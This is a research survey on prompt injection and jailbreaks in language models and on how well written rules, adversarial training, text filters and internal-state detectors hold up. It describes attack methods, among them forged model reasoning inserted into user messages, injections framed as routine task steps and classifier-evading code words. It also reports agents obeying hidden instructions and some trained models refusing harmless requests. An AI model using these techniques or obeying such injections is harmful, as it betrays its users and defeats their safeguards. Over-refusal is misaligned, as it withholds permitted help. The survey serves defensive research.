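In the first trial, the researchers ran one short chat about growing tomatoes through the smaller gpt-oss model three times: with its correct tags, with no tags, and with a single pair of user tags around the whole chat. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to each stretch of text's original role.

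| Tags | Model's reasoning | User's messages | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The probe still identified the reasoning in the second run, which it should not have been able to do if it had learned only the effect of tags. In the third run, where all the text was tagged as the user's, the reasoning scored 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network records "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same internal feature, and that sounding like reasoning has a stronger effect on that feature than the tag.

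One chat is little evidence for that, so they repeated the test on 200 conversations with four open-weight models: both sizes of gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3 30B. This time they put users' messages under a tool tag, where an injected command would appear. The messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than under the correct tag, and never more than 20% as tool text.

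For the system role, position had the effect that style had for other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The probe also helped to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 of the conflicts that Geng and colleagues had written. The ratio of system score to user score reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Misreading the role therefore seems to explain some of those failures but leaves many unexplained.

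The probe's probabilities must add up to 100%, so it cannot register "text in a user's message that sounds like reasoning". A score of 85% for reasoning therefore does not mean the tag has left no trace elsewhere in the activations. Nobody outside the companies can run the test on closed models.

### From a misread role to an obeyed command

Ye and colleagues built an attack to test whether misreading the source of text matters for security. They wrote text in the style of the model's own reasoning, concluding that a forbidden request was allowed, and placed it in the user's message. A model acts on its own reasoning without much further checking, but if it tracked the text's true source, it would give the forged reasoning no more weight than any other argument from a user.

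The researchers tested the forgery on both gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without it, even under standard jailbreaks, these models gave the forbidden help for at most 4% of a benchmark's 313 requests. With it, they did so for more than 80% of requests for gpt-oss and o4-mini, and for 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. The success rate on three models from other companies was 74% to 92%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries based on an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

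When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, rewrites that removed only some features of the original style lowered the success rate by less, and as the rate fell, the probe also identified the text less strongly as reasoning.

Because the researchers changed the text themselves, the result is evidence that the style, or something else the rewriting removed, causes the attack to work. The further claim that the attack works because the model misreads the text's role depends on the probe. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. But those attempts include both original and rewritten forgeries, so much of the rise may only reflect the difference already seen between the two versions.

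Their test of ordinary prompt injection is better evidence on this point. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of dummy passwords. The researchers kept the instruction the same but surrounded it with 212 different frames of words and marks. Some frames were statements that the text came from the user, some were imitations of other models' formats, and some were filler. Over 1,000 trials, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the instruction scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

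Frames that present text as coming from the user might be better attacks regardless of the probe's user score, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each frame presented. The user score still predicted success. They estimated that a score ten percentage points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. All of these trials used a single model.

### What happens when researchers edit the activations

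Even if a probe's score predicts the agent's behaviour well, the frame may affect the score and the behaviour separately. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) repeats two older warnings about work of this kind. A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it, and an edit to the activations can act through a pathway that the network does not normally use. The second problem makes the first harder to address, because editing the activations is the obvious way to test whether the network uses the information.

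Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did edit them in *Readable Before Actionable*. They define a sentence's "role" as whether the model should carry it out or only process it as text, whatever tag it is under. For example, one prompt tells the model to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76", and another tells it to summarise a note with the same words. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished such cases with an AUC of 0.92, even when quotation marks accompanied one role in training and the other in the test. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, performed at chance.

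They then computed the direction in which the two classes differ, d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/‖μ₁ − μ₂‖, where μ₁ is the average activation for instructions and μ₂ the average for data. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation. While the model processed one request, they replaced the component of its activations along d with the corresponding component from the other. In the layers they tested from 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of the choices, while replacing everything except that component changed 4% to 7%.

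This result is weaker evidence that role controls action than it looks, because both requests in a pair were genuine instructions and so had the same role. The patch must have carried something besides role along that direction, probably including which tool to call. Yu and colleagues accept that the experiment shows sensitivity to the direction but does not isolate the effect of role.

Real injections were harder to influence. On Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet injected instructions, attacks on Qwen succeeded in 35% of runs, and weakening the role direction barely changed that rate. The result was the same in Llama 3.1 8B. A different direction, computed from runs in which the agent had obeyed the injection or resisted it, lowered the success rate to 21% in Qwen and 20% in Llama. Because that direction was fitted to the outcome, it could reflect any difference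 between a hijacked agent and one that resists. These results are evidence against the idea that a single role signal decides whether an injection works. They do not refute Ye and colleagues, who measured another kind of role in other models.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) had more success with conflicts between system and user messages. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. Its activations predicted which message it would follow, and editing them raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The edit worked only with a carefully chosen direction in the activations, and the directions that best separated the cases overall gave much less control. The experiment covered one model and four conflicts.

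### Style is one cue among several

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) ask why models fail to keep track of roles when the task ought to be easy. They point out that outside text cannot contain the real markers, so a two-layer network could find the last marker and read the role that follows it.

One explanation is that training does not force a model to identify roles by their markers, which is the reliable method. In ordinary training data, a user's message sounds like a user, looks like a user's message and has the right markers. A model can identify the role correctly from any one of these cues, so training does not favour the markers. The other cues fail only when an attacker writes text that has them without the matching markers.

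To see which cues models use, Edelman and colleagues showed them a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. In one version, a message contained text typical of another role but no false formatting. In the other, the text was random web prose and only the formatting imitated a change of speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever erred in the first version but often did in the second. GPT-5.4 was more easily misled by content. "Style" is therefore too narrow a name for the problem, as the effects of position and plain declarations had already suggested.

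Combining both cues worked on every model tested, including recent ones. To separate the effect of impersonation from ordinary refusals, the test compared how often a model carried out an instruction hidden in a tool result with how often it did so when the user gave the same instruction. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied 30% of the time with the hidden version and 29% with the user's. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 48% and 50%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they were 22% and 35%. The test favours the attacker, because the tool passed on imitation markers that a careful developer would strip out. Still, a model that recognised the true source would have obeyed the hidden instruction far less often.

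Training against one cue did little to protect against the other. In a toy two-layer network, training to resist misleading content shifted the network's attention to the formatting, and false formatting then began to work. Edelman and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3.5 27B, which did very well on new examples of the kind of deception it was trained on. Training against false formatting gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content helped only a little against false formatting, with accuracy of at most 36% on a few kinds.

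### Recognising a role and remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish between perceiving a role, which should protect a model whatever the wording, and memorising attacks, which protects it only against similar ones. They argue that current models mostly memorise. In a test with 100 web pages, most of their models followed an ordinary injected command no more than 2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b did so 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning, every model followed the command 56% to 70% of the time. If the models had ignored the plain command because it came from a tool, they should also have ignored the one with forged reasoning.

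Memorising also makes the model less useful to its user. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will hesitate when its own user makes one. A model trained to doubt anything that sounds like reasoning will also doubt its own reasoning, unless it can solve the original problem of telling the two apart.

The two categories are probably too tidy, because how far a defence generalises seems to be a matter of degree. The retrained Qwen model coped with deceptions it had never seen, so it had learned more than a list of deceptions, but it failed when the deception used a different cue. Edelman and colleagues and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) have reused role probes as attack detectors, which avoids retraining the model.

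Some failures have little to do with recognising the speaker. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses the written reasoning of reasoning models to sort their errors into three types. In the first, the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction. In the second, it mentions all the instructions but ranks them wrongly, sometimes because it attributes one to the wrong source. In the third, the reasoning reaches the right decision but the answer doesn't follow it.

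*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies this scheme to cases where the system and the user ask for different tasks. Among replies that matched neither task's expected answer, the most common error in eight of nine models was the last kind, in which the model named the right task and then did it wrongly. The exception was Gemma 4 12B, where 54% of the errors came from failing to identify the instructions. Many errors of the last kind may be ordinary mistakes on the right task, so the figures probably exaggerate how often the hierarchy failed, but perfect knowledge of who wrote what would not have prevented these errors.

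### Two older explanations of jailbreaks

Ye and colleagues apply their account only to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source, but many jailbreaks do not. The most influential general explanation comes from an earlier paper, *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two features of how companies train models.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for following instructions and also for refusing some of them, and a user can set these aims against each other. Suppose a cookery assistant must not give out marmalade recipes. A user asks for one and adds that the reply must open with an enthusiastic yes. The added instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun that way, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

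The second explanation is "mismatched generalisation", in which a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gave it its abilities. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) illustrates this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A model can learn to read Base64 from the web even if every refusal it was trained on was in plain language. The cookery assistant might then refuse a request for marmalade in English but grant it in Base64. On this explanation, new skills also create new ways around a model's refusals, unless its safety training covers those skills too.

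Later work has mostly refined these ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well why particular attacks succeed. It classifies the weaknesses by which kinds of language the different stages of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls outside its safety training. The paper presents the result as support for that theory, but combining techniques also puts more pressure on the model to comply, so competing objectives would explain the result equally well.

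The experiments with forged reasoning distinguish better between the two explanations. Sensible arguments did no better than absurd ones, and arguments did not survive being rewritten in plain prose. Neither result would be expected if the attack worked by appealing to the model's helpfulness. Mismatched generalisation fits the results better, since the attack was new and safety training had presumably not included it. Edelman and colleagues likewise describe the misreading of roles as a failure on text unlike the training data. Role confusion may therefore be a special case of mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues' second cause, that also identifies the cue on which the model wrongly relied.

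Both of the older explanations concern training and do not explain what happens inside the network when a refusal fails. Yu and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the network still encodes the request as harmful.

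## Tests of written rules, safety training and text filters

Static tests cannot show whether a safeguard will stop attacks that differ from past ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 safeguards by letting the attacker keep revising the attacks. Most of the safeguards had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests, but the revised attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

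Three of the 12 safeguards are rules written into the prompt, three are forms of training, and four are text filters. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on keeping something secret from the attacker.

### An attacker who revises

All the attacks in the study repeat four steps: propose some wordings, score them, select the best, and update the search. Suppose an attacker wants the mail assistant to write a limerick. The attacker's program writes several versions of the gardening club's email and sends each to the assistant. A version that simply orders the assistant to write a limerick produces an ordinary summary and scores 1 out of 10. Another version says that members expect summaries to end with some verse, and the assistant mentions this custom to its user but doesn't write any verse. This version scores 5 because the response is closer to the goal, and the program bases its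 next versions on it.

In the study's search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions, eight at a time, from a pool of earlier attempts. Another model scored them from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure can't show which failed attempts came closer to working. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes more high-scoring text. They ran a white-box attack on one safeguard, using the target's gradients, and held a contest for human attackers.

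A program can sometimes earn a score without reaching the goal the score is meant to measure. In one test, the attacker had to make the model print a certain word. The attacker learned to repeat that word many times in the attack text, because language models tend to echo repetition. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

Most of their prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each of which combines a user's task with something the attacker wants, such as an email to an outsider. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one version of the attack worked, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed. The search also received each filter's confidence that a text was an attack, which a real service might well hide. These conditions are fair by Kerckhoffs's standard, because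 the tests are meant to show whether a persistent, well-informed attacker can find a way through. They don't measure how likely a stranger is to succeed with a single email.

The table shows the search attack's results for two models. For Gemini, it also shows the success rate of AgentDojo's standard static attack and the share of ordinary user tasks the model completed.

| Safeguard | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
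|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added safeguard. A developer relying on that test would have thought the model was already safe, and could not have learned whether any of the six safeguards helped.

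### Rules written into the prompt

Spotlighting marks which text comes from a trusted source and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the mail example, the request for a summary would appear before and after the gardening club's email. Both methods are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants.

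With Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, the static attack succeeded in 1% of the scenarios and the search attack in 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack. Prompt Sandwiching did somewhat better against the static attack on that model, but the search attack still succeeded in 95% of the scenarios. In one successful attack, the injected text presented the attacker's action as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the model of the task does not defend against this, because the attacker's action appears to be part of completing it.

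Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two methods do not make a model more robust, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini do not quite fit this. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in about 22 fewer of the 80 scenarios than without it. That difference is probably not due to chance, although results vary a good deal from one search to the next. They expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, but they did not try one.

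RPO defends against jailbreaks by adding computed text to the prompt instead of a handwritten rule. A program uses gradients to search for text that makes the model refuse a collection of known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, a standard set of forbidden requests. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and their gradient attack 96%. One successful jailbreak did little more than present the request as research for a spy novel.

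### Training on past attacks

StruQ is the defence closest in principle to the parameterised queries that protect databases. It puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers, and trains the model to obey only the instruction part. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), half of StruQ's training examples are ordinary tasks. The other half have an injected instruction in the data, in one of two styles, and the correct answer ignores it.

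The reinforcement learning attack defeated StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, usually with text that imitated a system prompt. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's lead authors, had helped to design StruQ. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that teaching models to trust labels also gives more influence to text that is wrongly labeled. An attacker who gets a model to mistake an email for a system message benefits from the model's training to obey system messages.

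AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The search attack raised this to 96%. In Nasr and colleagues' own runs, the static attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original Llama model and 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first success against the original and 37 against MetaSecAlign. The training made the attacker work harder, but a program can easily make 37 queries. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak safeguard that trains the model's internal states, succeeded 100% of the time.

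Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a safeguard of their own. They trained five new tokens without changing the model's weights. A developer can put these tokens before the input when security matters and omit them otherwise. On the largest benchmark, with more than 31,000 samples, handwritten injections succeeded 0.24% of the time, averaged over four models of seven or eight billion parameters. A white-box attack that used gradients succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.2% against the unprotected models. The tokens therefore provided a useful defence by roughly halving the strong attack's success rate, but testing with handwritten injections alone would have greatly overstated their protection.

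Image recognition researchers had the same problem earlier. Models trained on a fixed set of doctored images failed on newly doctored ones, and training gave real protection only when a program computed new attacks against the model as it learned.

### How models learn the instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy also comes from training, but it is meant to do more than resist injections. Wallace and colleagues wanted a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and disregard only those that conflict, so they made training examples of both kinds.

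To produce examples of lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, the researchers had a model split a composite request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "make it 20 lines long". They then placed these parts at different ranks, for example putting the first in the system message and the others in the user's message. The model being trained learned to write the poem it would have written if the system message had contained the whole request.

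When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains a false instruction that the model is now a greeting bot and must output only a greeting. The right answer is a list of verbs, including "output" from the false instruction. When the model could not ignore the lower-ranked instruction and carry on, it learned to refuse. Wallace and colleagues also trained a second model to write injections for web search results. In this first version, they treated every instruction in a search result as a conflict, including any the user would have wanted the model to follow.

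Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's resistance to requests for its system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. It also began to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The evaluation used attacks prepared in advance, and they warned that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

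*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, trains a model against an attacking model. Each exercise has a simple rule that a short program can check, such as that the answer must contain the word "kiwi". The attacker gets a limited number of tries to write a message that makes the model break the rule, and the model is then trained on the result. The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always works against the latest version. Some exercises penalise needless refusals. In one, the system message gives a password and adds that it is not confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

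Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way and then paid 127 people to attack it. The attackers could revise their attempts and earned bonuses for success. A person succeeded if they got the model to break the rule at least once in an assigned task.

| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
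| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The people attacking the trained model succeeded only a third as often even though they tried harder, which is evidence that the training helped against adaptive attackers. But the test used the same 19 types of task that the model had trained on. For injections in tool results, the main evidence is OpenAI's own static test, in which the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%. When Guo and colleagues trained another attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, although more slowly when the second model was checking the answers.

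The training slightly lowered scores for the quality and style of ordinary answers. It also made written rules less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction at the end of the prompt made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust, with a slight loss of ability. For the trained model, adding such measures brought small gains with a larger loss of ability, and some of them made it less robust.

### Text filters

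Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary filter from Google. All four check text before the agent reads it.

An attacker must find wording that the filter doesn't flag but that still makes the agent act, which should be harder than attacking an agent with no filter. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Protect AI and Model Armor, 94% against PromptGuard and 71% against PIGuard.

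Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter but only 39% with PIGuard, because the filter blocked text that the agent needed. Protect AI caused the same loss but gave much less protection. PromptGuard barely affected Gemini's ordinary work, but it reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%. A developer can adjust a filter's cut-off so that it blocks less harmless text but misses more attacks, or vice versa. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether PIGuard would keep its advantage at a cut-off that users could tolerate.

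### A request that looks like part of the job

Many of the texts that succeeded in the study, regardless of the safeguard, present the attacker's action as a routine step in the work the agent is already doing. They don't tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions. For instance, the agent may read that the attendance list in a calendar entry is out of date and the current one is available by email from the organiser, or that company policy requires a log entry for every change.

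The gardening club's email could do the same. Suppose the user asks the assistant which room the meeting is in, and the email says that the library has not yet confirmed the room and that anyone who needs the room number should write to a certain address for an automatic reply. If the address belongs to the club, a good assistant might well write to it, or at least offer to. But if it belongs to a stranger, an assistant that writes to it has been tricked into contacting them. The email's wording is the same in both cases, so a filter can't distinguish them from the text alone. It would also need information about who owns the address and whether the user wants the assistant to write to people.

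He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, that rules, filters and training all end up judging whether a text resembles known injections, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user. Attackers can reword an injection so that it looks different but has the same goal. One rewording the paper describes replaces the command with a noun phrase, so that an order to forward a report becomes a remark about the need for its forwarding. Another tells a past-tense story in which the action seems the natural next step.

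They also compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several safeguards on two small models. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on Qwen3 4B, and it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but they are in the same direction and come from a separate group.

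A safeguard that stopped all outside text from influencing an agent would also stop the agent from doing context-dependent tasks, such as those that require it to follow a configuration file. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark around such tasks and tested eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. The text filters were fast but failed against more sophisticated wording.

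### False alarms among a million documents

Even a filter that keeps its accuracy under attack can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injection. A filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will catch 90 injections and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms will be real.

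If a person spends two minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms, the review takes 336 hours. If software withholds every flagged document instead, nobody has to review them, but the agents lose 9,999 harmless documents that their users may need. An agent that reads 50 harmless documents for one task will hit at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This may partly explain why some of the filters made Gemini so much worse at ordinary tasks.

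For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only 90 harmless documents, or about one in 11,000. The 90% detection rate is also the kind of figure that comes from a static test. If attackers learn to write injections that the filter catches only 10% of the time, the company gets 10 real alarms and the same 9,999 false ones.

Filters are still useful, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. In the example above, 90 fewer injections reach an agent. But the company cannot treat the filter's result as proof that a document is safe or unsafe.

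### Filters that made jailbreaks expensive

The best results for text filters come from work on a different problem, stopping a model from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters at Anthropic to do this for its Claude models. They focused on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Someone without expertise would need many such answers and would not notice if a few were wrong.

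The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what is permitted and forbidden. A filter for the marmalade ban could have one that permits explanations of why fruit sets but forbids quantities and cooking times. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds, and programs then translate and paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Two filters are trained on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence.

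Anthropic invited 405 people to break the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a method that drew answers to all ten of the test's forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but those jailbreaks came from a prepared list, not from people revising their attempts.

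Attackers later broke through filters with low refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of a system with separate filters for requests and answers. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model use innocent code words in its answer, which the answer filter could not interpret without the request. Glukhov and colleagues described this disguise. Anthropic's next system had a filter that examined the request and the answer together.

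| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same design with an internal-state detector | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

A serious weakness is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. The numbers in the last three rows are too small to rank those systems. The zero for the third system covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The last system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack while flagging 0.05% of real traffic. If a filter flagged 0.05% of the harmless documents in the earlier example, it would raise about 500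 false alarms instead of 9,999.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak uses disguises. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. So the filters made jailbreaks slower to find and, at least in these two cases, less useful to an attacker.

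Several things probably explain why these filters held up better than the four in Nasr and colleagues' study. They are much larger models, adapted from the Claude family, so there is less of the gap in ability between filter and model that Ball and colleagues used in their proof. Jailbreaks are also easier to detect than prompt injections. A jailbreak has to end in a forbidden answer, however the user words the request, and a filter can watch for that answer. Prompt injections are harder to catch because, as Willison observed, they need not involve anything forbidden.

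### Checking each action against the user's request

RETA, a defense against prompt injection proposed by He and colleagues, trains a model to compare every action with the user's request before taking it. The request is a stable reference because an attacker can rewrite an email endlessly but cannot change what the user asked for. If an email contained an instruction to add a limerick to its summary, a mail assistant trained this way would reason that the user wants a summary, that the instruction came from the email, and that nothing in the user's request calls for a limerick.

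In the first stage of training, an attacking model learns to write injections that work on an unprotected copy of the agent. In a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, an attacker rewarded only for success settled on two patterns, and a model trained on its output became more vulnerable to a different family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore keeps a growing catalogue of attack strategies and gives the attacker extra reward for injections that the catalogue does not cover. In the second stage, the agent practises on the successful injections. It is rewarded for not doing what the attacker wants, for finishing the user's task, and for reasoning in which it points out any attempt to redirect it and works out its next action from the user's request alone.

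On AgentDojo, six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% against Qwen3 4B with this training and 3.75% against Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are far below those in Nasr and colleagues' study, but the test was easier. The same six attacks averaged only 32.1% and 14.2% on the two models without any safeguard, even though He and colleagues had picked cases in which the unprotected models were vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 75% to 100% of scenarios on unprotected models. The attacks in the RETA tests may have been weaker, or the small models may have been unable to carry out some of the attackers' tasks.

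The averages also rest on few cases, since each covers six attacks on 40 cases, or 240 runs. RETA's 2.92% on Qwen is seven successful attacks, and its 3.75% on Llama is nine. MetaSecAlign's training method, applied to the same models, allowed 30 and 12. RETA was clearly better on Qwen, but the difference of three runs on Llama could easily be chance. Averaging over attacks also favours the defence, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. The most successful one, a search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded against RETA in three of the 40 Qwen cases, or 7.5%. That is still a large reduction from its 57.5% success rate on the unprotected model.

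In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. In others, it refused to use information from an email or file that the user's task required. With RETA, Qwen finished the user's task in 55.8% of the runs under adaptive attack, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign's method. Context-dependent tasks are particularly difficult because the user's request alone does not determine the right action.

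All of these figures for RETA come from its designers. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% before outsiders reached 96%, which is a good reason to have RETA tested independently. Independent testers could target RETA's check with injections that present the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's request. They could count a case as lost if any attack succeeds, try larger models, and include jobs that depend on outside instructions. They could also run adaptive attacks on all 420 cases that He and colleagues reserved for static attacks. He and colleagues used only 40 cases for adaptive attacks because, at up to 800 queries per case, one search over the full set could require 336,000 runs of the agent.

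## Tests of detectors that read a model's internal state

An internal-state detector checks the activations and attention that an email produces in the model reading it, whereas a text filter checks only the words, which the attacker chose. Internal-state detectors are meant to catch injections however they are worded, on the assumption that a model being redirected always shows much the same signs. The readings require almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute them anyway to write its reply.

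### From a reading to a rule

Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and the list is typically thousands of numbers long. Some properties of a text correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, and the more strongly a text has the property, the further its activations lie in that direction. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a comparison of detectors by Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of the company Operant AI, cites earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness, harmfulness and refusal. A detector can measure how far a new text's activations lie along one of them.

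The usual tool is a linear probe, like those used to measure roles. It computes a score z = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b are learned from labelled examples. Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0. If the gardening club's ordinary email gives activations of 0.5 and 1, it scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the version with the line about the limerick gives 2 and 1, it scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The developer picks a threshold, say 1.5, and decides what the software does with anything that scores higher, such as blocking the email or sending it to a slower, better filter.

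Attention Tracker uses attention instead. A network has many attention heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens differently. The method first finds the heads whose attention moves away from the user's request when an injection is present. If a user asks for a summary of an email, one of these heads might give 6% of its attention to the request and 2% to the email just before the reply, so the request's share of the two is 6/8, or 0.75. If the email contains an injection, the figures might be 2% and 6%, and the share drops to 0.25. The detector's score is one minus the average share across these heads, so it would rise from 0.25 to 0.75 if they all behaved like this one.

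### Five methods on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey (October 2026) tested five methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts that combined a task, such as summarising a support ticket, with outside text containing an injection, and 1,000 prompts with the same layout but harmless text. A judging model found that Qwen materially followed the injection in 800 of the attacks and Gemma in 569. These counts do not show how often injections work in general, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded.

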